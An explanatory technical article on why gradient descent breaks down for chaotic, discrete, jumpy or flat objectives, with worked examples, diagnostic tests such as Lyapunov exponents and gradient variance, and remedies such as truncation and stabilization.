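# Optimizing chaotic, discrete and non-differentiable objectives, where gradient descent breaks down

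## What gradient descent needs, and how an objective can deny it

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. It repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that determine its output) in the direction that improves an objective. The objective is either a loss to be lowered, such as the average error of the network's predictions, or a reward to be raised. The gradient is the list of the objective's partial derivatives, one per parameter. Each is the rate at which the objective changes when that parameter changes and the others stay fixed. To lower a loss, the optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small positive number, the step size, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

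The loss a² + 3b² equals 7 at a = 2, b = 1, and its partial derivatives there are 2a = 4 and 6b = 6. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to a = 1.6 and b = 0.4, and the loss falls to 3.04. With a step size of 0.5, the same gradient leads to a = 0 and b = −2, and the loss rises to 12. The gradient is correct in both cases, but it describes the slope only at the starting point. How far a step can follow it and still lower the loss depends on how quickly the slope changes nearby.

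Gradient descent needs a gradient that takes a manageable amount of computation and points towards better parameters over a step of useful length. Backpropagation meets the first need for a very large class of objectives, but nothing guarantees the second.

### What backpropagation delivers

The obvious way to find a gradient is to nudge each parameter in turn, re-evaluate the objective, and divide the change by the size of the nudge. With n parameters, this takes n + 1 evaluations. Backpropagation gets all n derivatives from one forward run and one backward run. In the forward run, the computer evaluates the objective and stores every intermediate result. In the backward run, it works out how strongly the final value depends on each intermediate result, starting with the last. By the chain rule, that dependence is a sum over the operations that used the result, which the computer has already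 processed. The gradient is complete when the backward run reaches the parameters.

The backward run saves computation by sharing work between the partial derivatives. For a product of n variables, each partial derivative is the product of all the other variables. Computing them one by one takes on the order of n² multiplications, while the backward run takes on the order of n. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) state the general theorem in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work. If a program evaluates the objective in T elementary operations, then the value and the whole gradient together take at most C·T operations, where the constant C does not depend on the number of parameters.

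*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) puts the computation needed for a gradient at less than 6 times that of evaluating the function once, and typically 2 to 3 times. In its test on a thermodynamic formula with 43 variables, backpropagation took about twice as long as one evaluation, and nudging the variables one at a time took about 26 times as long. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a multiple of 4 to 5. For a neural network, the multiple can be found by counting operations. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a language model for code, counts two operations per weight for the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four for the backward pass, which has to find derivatives with respect to both the weights and the inputs. Together, the two passes take about three times as much computation as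 a forward pass alone.

A factor of three is small compared with the work of estimating the gradient by nudging each parameter in turn. The model page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, an open-weight language model from November 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, so a single update would take 2.8 trillion evaluations. As Gasnikov and colleagues point out, an evaluation yields one number for T operations, while a gradient yields n numbers, one per parameter, for the same order of work. Computing the full table of second derivatives takes on the order of n·T operations.

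Backpropagation uses memory because the computer must store intermediate results until the backward pass has used them. It also requires a program to run backward through, which isn't available when the objective comes from a physical measurement or a closed simulation package.

### Unrolls, loops and noisy estimates

Many objectives are computed by repeating the same step. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) writes such a computation as s(t+1) = f(s(t), θ), where s is the state, θ the parameters and f the step. In a physics simulation, the state holds positions and velocities, and θ might be the weights of a robot's controller. In a looped transformer, the kind of language model that *Truncate or Not?* (2026) examines, f is a block of layers that the model applies several times to its own output. An unroll is such a computation written out as one long chain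 so that backpropagation can run through it.

Training is itself a computation of this kind, in which the state is the set of weights and each step is one update. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes methods that unroll K gradient steps to learn a good starting point for them. There are then two nested optimizations. The inner loop trains a model, and the outer loop changes the starting point, step size or whole update rule used in that training.

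By the chain rule, the derivative of an unroll depends on a product of Jacobians, one per step. The Jacobian of a step is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. If the state is a single number, each Jacobian is also a single number. Over a hundred steps, a factor of 1.1 per step compounds to nearly 14,000, and a factor of 0.9 to less than 0.00003.

An optimizer rarely has the exact gradient of its objective. It usually estimates the gradient from a random batch of data or a few random runs of a simulator, and these estimates can be wrong in two ways. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average of the estimates over many repetitions. Variance measures how widely individual estimates scatter around their own average. Suppose the true derivative is 4. An estimator that returns 3 or 5 with equal probability has no bias and a variance of 1, and averaging more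 samples brings the result closer to 4. If an estimator always returns 3.5, it has no variance, but its error stays at 0.5 however many samples are averaged. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, prefer unbiased estimates because they allow convergence guarantees, and low-variance estimates because they allow larger steps.

### Chaos, jumps, discrete choices, flatness

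The gradient of a chaotic computation can be exact but useless for optimization. Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 is replaced with 4x(1 − x), and this is repeated fifty times. The result stays between 0 and 1, but its derivative with respect to the starting number is typically of the order of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, because the distance between two nearby starts doubles at each step on average. The logarithm of this per-step growth factor is the Lyapunov exponent, the usual measure of chaos. The derivative describes a stretch of curve only about 10⁻¹⁵ wide, so any longer step leads to an unrelated result. Metz and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated walking robot. The variance of the gradient across random runs grew exponentially with the length of the unroll, even though the objective looked smooth when averaged over those runs.

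Jumps cause the opposite problem, because the gradient does not reflect them. A ball thrown at a wall may drop at its foot, while a slightly faster throw clears it. In one dimension, such an objective is a step function, with a reward of 0 when θ is below zero and 1 otherwise. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. An optimizer that follows this gradient from θ = −1 therefore never moves, though the full reward is one unit away. Automatic differentiation software does not detect the jump either. Baydin and colleagues explain that it differentiates the operations the program ran but not the branching that selected them, so the derivative does not reflect whether a small change in θ would have sent the program down another branch.

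A kink is much milder than the jump in a step function, because the objective stays continuous across it. The absolute value of x has no derivative at zero, and modern networks are full of such kinks. Automatic differentiation can return a wrong number there. Gasnikov and colleagues give the example of |x| − |x|, which is zero everywhere, yet its formal derivative at x = 0 comes out as 2 if the rule picks different slopes for the two terms. They note that what the software returns is still good enough to prove that stochastic gradient descent converges almost surely.

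Discrete choices have no gradient. A network can have 12 layers or 13, but not 12.001, so there is no rate of change to compute. In other problems, a gradient can exist but provide no information. *Boiling Down Uncertainty* (2026) treats a planning problem whose answer is a whole number. The objective is constant over whole regions and changes only where the answer changes, so its gradient is zero within each region.

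Flatness is the hardest of the four to notice. An objective can be smooth, free of chaos and easy to differentiate, and its gradient can still carry no information about the goal. The standard example is parity, where the task is to predict whether a string of d bits has an odd or even number of ones among a hidden subset of positions. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah drew the subset at random and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d units, which is large enough to represent any such rule. As d grew, accuracy after a fixed number of updates fell, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

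Their explanation compares the gradients that different hidden subsets would produce at the same weights. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and the corresponding rules are uncorrelated with one another. The variance of the gradient across subsets is then provably at most G²/2ᵈ, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. At d = 30, the divisor is about a billion. The gradient is practically the same whichever subset is the right one, so following it cannot reveal the right subset. The bound holds for any architecture, however deep or wide the network. It applies only when the subset is unknown; a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all d bits, where the subset is fixed in advance.

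### The smoothed objective and two ways to estimate its gradient

One remedy for several of these failures is to optimize a smoothed objective, which is the average of the original objective over random perturbations of the parameters. The perturbations are usually drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma. For the step function, the smoothed objective is the probability that θ plus the noise is above zero, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as θ increases. At θ = −1 with sigma = 1, its value is 0.16 and its slope is 0.24, so an optimizer has a direction to follow.

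There are two ways to estimate that slope from samples. The pathwise estimate differentiates through the computation at many randomly perturbed points and averages the results. The black-box estimate evaluates the objective at each perturbed point, weights each perturbation by the objective's value there, and averages, so it doesn't need to differentiate through the computation.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) use the step function as their counterexample in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* Every pathwise sample is zero because the step is flat wherever a sample lands. The pathwise estimate therefore has zero variance but is wrong, and the agreement among its samples could be mistaken for precision. The black-box estimate gives the correct slope. From θ = −1, about 16% of perturbations reach the reward of 1, those perturbations average about 1.5, and the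 product is the true slope of 0.24. Suh and colleagues prove that the black-box estimate remains unbiased when the objective has jumps, whereas their proof for the pathwise estimate requires continuity.

Unbiased here means unbiased for the smoothed objective, which differs slightly from the original objective. *Agentic ESOpt*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning language-model agents, shows that for smooth objectives the gap between the two gradients is, to leading order, proportional to sigma squared, so halving sigma cuts the gap to about a quarter.

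When the computation is smooth and well behaved, the pathwise estimate is usually less noisy than the black-box estimate. Chaos can reverse this, as Metz and colleagues show with the toy loss 0.1·sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1, a shallow bowl with ripples 0.1 high. Between x = −10 and x = 10, the slope of the bowl never exceeds 0.2, but the slope of the ripples grows with w and reaches about 9.5 at w = 300. Perturbations with sigma = 0.3 average the ripples away, so the smoothed objective is close to the plain bowl. Each pathwise sample still includes the full slope of the ripple at that point, so the variance of the pathwise estimate keeps rising with w. The variance of the black-box estimate stays constant because the ripples' height does not change. Mohamed and colleagues ran similar comparisons on other simple functions and found no universal ranking.

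The black-box estimate doesn't need slopes, but it needs more function evaluations as the number of parameters grows. For smooth convex objectives with exact function values, Gasnikov and colleagues report that it takes about n times as many evaluations as a gradient method needs gradients, where n is the number of parameters. That factor would rule the method out for any large network if it applied in full, but they hypothesize that fine-tuning a language model may behave as if it had far fewer dimensions than it has parameters. The comparison also changes in a long chaotic unroll, because the factor of n stays fixed while the variance of the pathwise estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

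Smoothing helps only in some cases. It gets an optimizer off an exactly flat region if some perturbations reach past the edge. It does not help with parity, because the bound applies at every setting of the weights and averaging uninformative gradients gives another uninformative gradient. One also cannot perturb the choice between two architectures until it is expressed through continuous numbers, such as the probability of picking each.

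### The weights and everything around them

Gradient descent sets the 2.8 trillion weights of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it does not design the model's architecture. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), the developers replaced some of its predecessor's full-attention layers, in which every position in a text can draw on every earlier one, with sparse layers that reduce the computation needed for long texts. Developers cannot find such a swap by taking derivatives with respect to the weights.

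The looped transformers in *Truncate or Not?* present a smaller version of the same problem. Their designers must choose how many times to apply the repeated block and how many of those repetitions to backpropagate through. A backward pass through the block takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so two loops with backpropagation through both use the same compute per token (a word or piece of a word) as four loops with backpropagation through one. The paper compares models trained both ways to determine which is better.

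Designers can sometimes avoid hard objectives. Metz and colleagues observe that the aim in language modeling is a model that performs well, so if one architecture has chaotic dynamics, its designers can pick another that is easier to train. Somebody who simulates a robot's feet striking the ground has no such choice, because the simulation has to match the real physics. But picking another architecture is itself a discrete choice, as are many decisions that people or automated searches make about the optimizer, the training data and the code. The practical problem is to find which of these choices can be reformulated so that gradients can guide them, and how to search among the rest when each trial may require a training run and return a single number.

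## Testing whether a long computation is too chaotic to differentiate

A few short experiments before a long training run can show whether the gradient of an unrolled computation is usable. Most of them test, directly or indirectly, whether the product of the Jacobians of its steps grows exponentially.

### How the product arises

Suppose an unroll s(t+1) = f(s(t), θ) starts from a fixed state s(0), and the loss depends only on the final state. Each step uses θ, so a small change in θ affects the final state through every step. Let A(t) be the Jacobian of step t with respect to the state, and B(t) its Jacobian with respect to the parameters. In a three-step unroll, the derivative of the final state with respect to θ is B(2) + A(2)B(1) + A(2)A(1)B(0). The first term is the effect of θ on the last step, which reaches the final state directly. The second is its effect on the middle step, which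 passes through one more step, and the third is its effect on the first step, which passes through two more.

Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of differentiable physics simulation, give the general formula for T steps:

ds(T)/dθ = Σ A(T−1) A(T−2) ⋯ A(t+1) B(t), summed over t from 0 to T−1.

Multiplying this by the derivative of the loss with respect to the final state gives the gradient. If the loss has a term for every step, as a robot's total reward does, the gradient contains one such sum for each term.

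The first step's contribution contains T − 1 Jacobians. Suppose the state and the parameter are single numbers, every B is 1 and every A is the same number a. The sum is then 1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1). Over 100 steps, it is about 138,000 for a = 1.1 and about 10 for a = 0.9, but in the second case the first step contributes only 0.00003. A vanishing gradient can therefore be moderate in size overall while containing almost no information about effects that take many steps to appear.

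### A map that doubles every error

The earlier example of chaos, s' = 4s(1 − s), is the logistic map, which is simple enough to work through exactly. Its derivative is 4 − 8s. Starting from s = 0.2, the first five derivatives are 2.4, −1.12, −3.37, 1.69 and −2.58, and their product is −39.4. After ten steps the product is about 909.

The individual factors look erratic, but a change of variable gives a simple formula for their product. If s is written as sin²φ, each step doubles φ, because 4 sin²φ cos²φ = sin²(2φ). After n steps the state is sin²(2ⁿφ), and its derivative with respect to the starting value is 2ⁿ times sin(2ⁿ⁺¹φ)/sin(2φ). The ratio of sines fluctuates from step to step without growing, so the long-run growth comes entirely from 2ⁿ. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, which corresponds to growth of about 1,000-fold in 10 steps.

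The same formula gives the shape of the graph. As the starting value runs from 0 to 1, the state after n steps rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 2ⁿ⁻¹ times, which makes 512 humps after 10 steps and about 560 trillion after 50. Every hump has a height of 1, however narrow. The average over all starting values is very close to a half after 10 steps.

Growth at this rate also amplifies rounding errors. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so an error in the last digit grows to the size of the state itself after about 53 steps. After that, the computed trajectory is no longer the one the user specified. This complicates the standard check on derivative code, which compares the computed gradient with the effect of a small nudge. After 50 steps of the logistic map, the nudge would have to be well below 10⁻¹⁵, which is so small that rounding error swamps it. The check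 works better on a short unroll, where a mismatch points to a bug.

### Plotting the loss along a line

The first test doesn't need gradients. The user fixes all random seeds, picks a direction in parameter space and evaluates the loss at closely spaced points along it, then repeats this for several unroll lengths. With the seeds fixed, any roughness in the loss curve comes from the dynamics rather than from sampling.

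Metz and colleagues did this for Ant, a walking robot simulated in the physics package Brax and controlled by a neural network. The loss was smooth along a random line for a small number of simulation steps, but became highly sensitive to the controller's weights as the number of steps rose.

They then made the same plot for a learned optimizer, an update rule that is itself a small trained network. In the inner loop, it trained small networks on one fixed batch from MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The outer loss was the average log loss over the whole unroll. With few inner steps the curve was smooth, and with many it alternated between smooth and sharply curved stretches. However, many randomly chosen directions gave flat curves. They picked the plotted starting point and direction from ten candidates because these showed the instability well. One smooth plot is therefore weak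 evidence that a computation is safe to differentiate, so it is worth trying several directions.

The third system was a box of disks in two sizes. The unroll is the optimizer that pushes the disks into a low-energy arrangement, the parameter is the diameter of the smaller disks, and the loss is the final energy. From random starting positions, small changes led to quite different packings. After 256 steps, the energy varied greatly from one random start to another, especially when the small disks were very small, but the average over starts changed smoothly with the diameter. The same code can be well behaved from other starting positions. Earlier work had tuned the same diameter by differentiating through the optimizer, but it started the disks close to a stable packing, where small changes lead back to the same arrangement.

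Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, measure roughness in all directions at once instead of along a single line. They add random noise with standard deviation sigma to every parameter, record the variance of the objective and repeat with different values of sigma. If the objective has a bounded slope near the starting parameters, halving sigma cuts the variance to about a quarter or less, so a plot of log variance against log sigma has a slope of at least about 2. A plot slope clearly below 2 indicates a rougher surface. The plot slope was 1.98 for an inverted pendulum, their non-chaotic case. For the acrobot, a control task known for chaotic motion, they estimated that changes in the objective scale as the distance between parameter settings to the power 0.43, so halving that distance reduces the difference in scores by only about a quarter.

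Their theory explains when such roughness can arise. In reinforcement learning, the objective usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for each step into the future. Chaos multiplies the difference between two runs by e^λ per step, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, while discounting multiplies the weight of that difference by γ. If λ is greater than −ln γ, the differences grow faster than their weights shrink, and an objective that sums over an infinite future may have no gradient at all. For the logistic map, the threshold is γ = 0.5. With the common choice of γ = 0.99, an exponent of just over 0.01 is enough. Wang and colleagues point out that a finite unroll of smooth steps always has a gradient, and their experiments summed 1,000 steps. So in practice, a slope below 2 shows that the objective is rough at the noise scales tested, which are the scales an optimizer's steps have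 to cross.

### Gradient variance against unroll length

The second test is to compute the pathwise gradient for many random seeds and plot its variance against the unroll length, with the variance on a logarithmic axis. A rising straight line means the variance grows exponentially.

Metz and colleagues found the exponential growth for the Ant at several settings of the controller's weights, and its rate depended strongly on the setting. For the learned optimizer, they perturbed the weights with noise of standard deviation 0.01. At some settings the variance grew modestly as they added inner steps, but it exploded at a setting 0.008 away along the plotted line. In the disk system, the variance rose quickly with the number of optimizer steps, and fastest for the smallest disks.

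Taking more samples cannot compensate for this. The typical error of an average is the standard deviation of one sample divided by the square root of the number of samples. If the standard deviation doubles at every step, as it does for derivatives of the logistic map, each additional step requires four times as many samples for the same accuracy, and ten additional steps require about a million times as many.

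How fast the spread of the gradients grows matters as much as whether it grows. Shu and colleagues launched a simulated chain of masses and springs between two walls, varying the launch very slightly each run. The spread grew about seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps, doubling roughly every 200 steps. With only one wall, the chain bounced once and flew off, and the spread stayed flat. They did not measure a Lyapunov exponent and do not claim that the chain is chaotic. At the growth rate seen with two walls, 100 more steps would require only about twice as many samples, which would be feasible for many users.

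Shu and colleagues recommend comparing the pathwise variance with the variance of a black-box estimate at the same unroll length. They treat a larger pathwise variance as a warning but not as conclusive, because the two estimates can also differ in bias, in how much computation they need and in exactly which quantity they estimate. A small variance doesn't guarantee a correct gradient either, since the gradient of a simulator with jumps can have low variance and still be wrong.

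### Growth rates from the Jacobians

The third test examines the Jacobians and can explain the results of the first two. Metz and colleagues compared an ordinary random initialization of the Ant controller's weights with the same initialization multiplied by 0.01, which they chose so that the gradient would not explode.

For each set, they computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the 90th step, the largest eigenvalue at every step, and the largest eigenvalue of the accumulated product. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. With the random initialization, many eigenvalues were larger than 1 in absolute value, and both the accumulated product and the gradient grew exponentially. With the scaled-down weights, many eigenvalues were close to 1, the product grew little or not at all, and the gradient did not explode.

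The robot and the simulator were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the controller. Training changes the controller, so a test result at initialization may not hold later, and the test is worth repeating as training proceeds. Metz and colleagues warn that optimization generally moves a system toward its unstable regions. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a neural network learning to imitate a physical system can also behave chaotically early in training, even if the physical system does not.

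The eigenvalues of single steps can suggest growth when the steps together shrink the state, or shrinkage when they stretch it. Suppose one step doubles the first coordinate of the state and quarters the second, and the next quarters the first and doubles the second. Each step has a largest eigenvalue of 2, yet together they halve both coordinates. Now suppose one step replaces (x, y) with (0, 2x) and the next replaces (x, y) with (2y, 0). Both steps have only zero eigenvalues, but together they turn (1, 0) into (4, 0). *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) therefore defines the exponent using the product of all the steps. It takes the logarithm of the largest factor by which the product can stretch any vector, then divides by the number of steps.

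A program can estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent without computing the full product of Jacobians. It starts with a random vector of length 1, which represents a tiny difference between two runs. At each step, it multiplies the vector by the Jacobian, records the logarithm of the new length and rescales the vector to length 1. The average of the recorded logarithms is the estimate. For the five steps of the logistic map worked out above, the estimate is 0.73, already close to the true value of 0.69. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) notes that the calculation is straightforward if the simulator is written in software that supports automatic differentiation.

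*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) applied this recipe to a transformer trained to imitate the Lorenz system, a textbook example of chaos with three equations. It discarded the first 2,000 steps to let the state settle into its usual pattern, then estimated the exponent from the next 3,000 in double precision. The estimate had the same sign as the real system's exponent at all ten parameter settings. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists measuring the exponent for text generation by language models as an open problem. In that setting, the exponent would describe how one altered token affects later ones.

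A positive exponent does not prove chaos. Wang and colleagues note that an unstable equilibrium, such as a pencil balanced on its tip, also produces one. The distinction matters little for optimization while the state stays near the balance point, because the gradient grows in both cases.

Gradients can also be wrong without exploding. In another experiment, Shu and colleagues differentiated the motion of a chain of 24 masses with respect to the stiffness of each spring. Over 300 steps, the size of the derivative varied by a factor of only 15, too little to alert someone monitoring it. They then computed the gradient in both double precision and single precision, which carries about seven digits, and measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if their directions agree and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine was close to 1 at 40 steps, 0.79 at 80 and 0.48 at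 320, although the two losses differed by only about two parts in ten thousand.

The cause was rounding in the simulated motion. The cosine stayed above 0.999 when the motion was kept in double precision and only the derivative arithmetic was done in single precision. Simulators on graphics processors commonly use single precision, so recomputing one gradient at higher precision is a useful fourth test. A change in direction doesn't prove that optimization will fail, but beyond the length where it appears, the gradient needs testing before anyone relies on it.

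### Recurrent networks that have to be chaotic

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence by repeatedly applying the same step to an internal state, taking in one new input each time. Researchers use these networks to model weather records, brain signals and other time series, many of which are chaotic. In *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) proved that chaos creates a problem that persists across all the popular recurrent architectures.

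Their theorem concerns a network whose states settle onto a chaotic attractor, a set of states that trajectories approach and then move through chaotically. For almost every starting state that leads there, the product of Jacobians between two distant times grows exponentially with the time between them, and the gradient of the loss diverges as the sequence gets longer. The theorem covers standard recurrent networks, piecewise-linear networks, and the two common gated designs, LSTM and GRU, which engineers introduced to make gradients more stable over long sequences.

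The proof starts from the definition of a chaotic trajectory, which has a positive Lyapunov exponent λ. This exponent is the long-run growth rate of the Jacobian product, so the product must eventually grow roughly like e^(λT). Oseledets's multiplicative ergodic theorem extends this from one trajectory to almost all trajectories that approach the same attractor. Mikhaeil and colleagues show separately that the gradient with respect to the parameters diverges too. For networks that settle into a stable fixed point or a repeating cycle, they prove that the Jacobian product shrinks to zero and the gradient remains bounded.

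Together, the two theorems imply that a network that reproduces a chaotic system must itself be chaotic, so its gradients explode. A network restricted to keep every Lyapunov exponent at or below zero avoids exploding gradients but can no longer fit the data. Linear recurrent layers are an example. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) explains that their Jacobian is the same matrix at every step, whatever the state. A designer can therefore control the gradient by constraining that matrix's eigenvalues, but a linear recurrence cannot generate chaos by itself.

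The explosion also occurs outside recurrent networks. *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) reports it in a neural ordinary differential equation, a model that learns a system's rate of change in continuous time. After training on the Lorenz system, the model's Jacobians and the quantities passed back by differentiation both grew explosively with the length of the simulation.

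The theorem describes the limit of infinitely long sequences, so gradients can still be useful over shorter ones when the exponent is small. Mikhaeil and colleagues use ln 2/λ, the time in which a small error doubles, as a guide to how many steps one can usefully differentiate through. For the logistic map, this is a single step. For a temperature record from a weather station in Jena, Germany, with seasonal cycles removed, they estimated an exponent of about 0.017, which gives about 41 steps.

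### When the algorithm converges but its derivative gets worse

An unroll can also give a bad gradient without chaos. Suppose the inner loop solves an optimization problem whose solution depends on a setting u, and the outer loop needs the derivative of that solution with respect to u. The usual method is to run the solver for several steps and differentiate through them. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the error in this derivative can increase at first even while the solver steadily approaches the solution.

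A one-variable problem shows the effect. The inner loss is ux²/2 − x, which has its minimum at x = 1/u. At u = 1 the solution is 1, and its derivative with respect to u is −1. Gradient descent starts from x = −9 with a step size of 0.01. The error in x starts at 10 and shrinks by 1% per step, to about 4 after 90 steps. The unrolled derivative starts at 0, because the starting point does not depend on u, so its error starts at 1. That error rises to 4.1 at step 90, where the computed derivative is about +3.1. This has the wrong sign, so an outer loop that relied on it would move u in the wrong direction. The derivative's error falls back to 1 at about step 360.

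The derivative is wrong because the early steps happen far from the solution. While x is negative, raising u increases the next x, but at the solution raising u decreases it. The derivative accumulates these early effects, and they take time to fade.

Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extended the analysis from quadratic problems to any smooth algorithm in which each step brings the state closer to the solution by at least a fixed factor ρ < 1. After k steps, they prove, the derivative error is at most

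ρᵏD + kρᵏ⁻¹ΓE,

where D is the initial error in the derivative, E is the initial distance from the solution, and Γ depends mainly on how quickly the Jacobians of a step change with the state. The first term only shrinks. The second grows at first because each of the k steps adds an error in proportion to its distance from the solution. With ρ = 0.99, the factor kρᵏ⁻¹ climbs from 1 to about 37 near step 100 and needs about 645 steps to return to 1. This is an upper bound, so the rise doesn't have to happen, but the one-variable example reaches the bound exactly.

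The early part of this rise could look like chaos on a plot of gradients against unroll length, but the Jacobian test can tell them apart. In a converging algorithm of this kind, every Jacobian shrinks every vector, so the exponent is negative. A longer unroll therefore eventually corrects the derivative, whereas in a chaotic computation it makes the problem worse.

A faster algorithm shortens the initial phase of rising error, but larger steps don't always help. For gradient descent on quadratic problems, Scieur and colleagues found that the step size with the fastest eventual convergence can still produce this phase. Its length is proportional to the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the inner loss. Smaller steps can avoid the rise, but they make later convergence slower.

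Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the solver for T′ steps before differentiation begins, which shrinks the troublesome term by a further factor of ρ to the power T′. This need not take more computation. If differentiating a step takes three times as much work as running it, then running 800 steps and differentiating only the last 400 takes the same total work as running and differentiating 500. Starting each inner loop from the previous loop's solution has a similar effect, because the solver then skips most of the early steps, far from the solution, where the errors arise.

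## Keeping the gradient by stabilizing or shortening the computation

An exploding gradient does not always rule out backpropagation. A user can change the computation so that its Jacobians stop growing, or keep the computation and replace its exact gradient with a less complete but better-behaved one. The choice depends on whether the computation must match a real system and on what the objective measures.

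### Changing the system

A network designer can choose steps whose Jacobians stay close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The easiest approach is to choose initial weights that make each step nearly copy its state. Metz and colleagues describe a recurrent network initialized this way, so the eigenvalues of its Jacobians start near 1. This takes no extra computation, but the weights change during training, and the gradient can still explode or vanish later.

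Residual connections build the identity permanently into the architecture. Each step adds a correction to its input, s' = s + εg(s), so its Jacobian is the identity plus ε times the Jacobian of g. If the state is a single number, g has a slope of 1 and ε is 0.01, then 100 steps magnify a small change by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* calls these connections essential for training deep networks and notes that simple numerical solvers have the same form, with the time step as ε. However, a smaller time step does not stabilize a chaotic simulator, because covering the same simulated time takes proportionally more steps. With ε = 0.001, it takes 1,000 steps instead of 100, and 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ is again about 2.7.

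At each step, gated recurrent networks such as the LSTM multiply their memory by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and then add new information. The derivative along this path is the product of the gates, so it cannot explode, and with gates of 0.99 it is still 0.37 after 100 steps. The gradient also flows through the gates, which depend on the state, so the design does not guarantee that the whole gradient stays bounded. It does make gradients much more robust in tasks that do not require chaos, but the theorem of Mikhaeil and colleagues still applies to tasks that do.

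A designer can also penalize instability. Ingraham and colleagues (2018), cited by Metz and colleagues, trained a model of protein structure to avoid increasing the distance between nearby states. If no step increases these distances, the system cannot be chaotic. Climate scientists have used "nudging", an extra term in the loss that keeps the state near a reference trajectory and slows the growth of the gradient.

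Such changes are rarely an option for a simulator that has to match reality. Even softening the contacts between bodies to smooth the derivatives changes the physics.

### Truncating the backward pass

With truncation, the program still runs the whole unroll and evaluates the full objective, but it cuts the backward pass into pieces and differentiates only within each piece. This removes the gradient terms with the longest products of Jacobians, which are the most likely to explode. Truncation can also save memory, because the computer can discard the intermediate results of one piece before starting the next.

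Metz and colleagues tested truncation on the simulated Ant. They ran its controller for 400 steps, blocked the backward pass every t steps, and trained with stochastic gradient descent at many values of t. Without truncation, an extensive search over training settings found no useful controller. Long truncation lengths also failed. With short ones, the Ant learned to lunge a little way forward and stay on its feet. Only a narrow band of intermediate lengths produced a walking gait. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that does not differentiate through the simulator, easily outperformed every controller they trained with these gradients.

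Truncating the backward pass after a few steps can bias the gradient enough to reverse its sign. Suppose an action lowers the reward by 1 now and raises a state variable by 1. At each step, the variable adds 0.2 times its value to the reward and then shrinks by 10%. The action therefore adds later rewards of 0.2, 0.18, 0.162 and so on, which sum to 2, for a net gain of 1. If the backward pass counts only the first five of these rewards, they sum to 0.82, and the action appears to be worth −0.18. An optimizer would then avoid the action, however many runs it averaged. The sign becomes correct when seven rewards are counted, and with 20 the estimate is +0.76.

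This example isn't chaotic, since every Jacobian is 0.9. In a chaotic system, a longer window reduces the bias but makes the variance grow exponentially, which would explain why so few truncation lengths worked for the Ant. Cutting at fixed points also treats actions unequally, because the gradient omits nearly all the consequences of an action just before a cut. Ingraham and colleagues instead shrank the backward signal a little at every step, so that long products of Jacobians shrink gradually rather than being dropped at a boundary.

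For objectives that average over time, *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) puts the longest useful window for differentiation at about 1/λ, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Beyond that, the gradient's direction no longer reflects the true sensitivity. The paper therefore differentiates through short segments of simulated climate, where the gradients from backpropagation match the measured effects of small parameter changes. In longer segments, the weather makes the gradients noisy.

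Within such a limit, the bias can be harmless. *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) trained a network inside a chaotic fluid simulation over windows of 40 steps. Exact gradients, truncated gradients and two other approximations all reduced the loss similarly, and the approximate gradients stayed closely aligned with the exact one.

### Objectives that end too soon

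Shortening the objective itself creates a different bias. The optimizer can steadily improve the shortened objective while making the long-run result worse. *Gradient-Aware AI Agents for Autonomous Turbulence Model Discovery via Differentiable CFD* (2026) instead computes the objective over the whole simulated run and takes derivatives through only the last few windows. A user can still tell from the full objective whether training is working.

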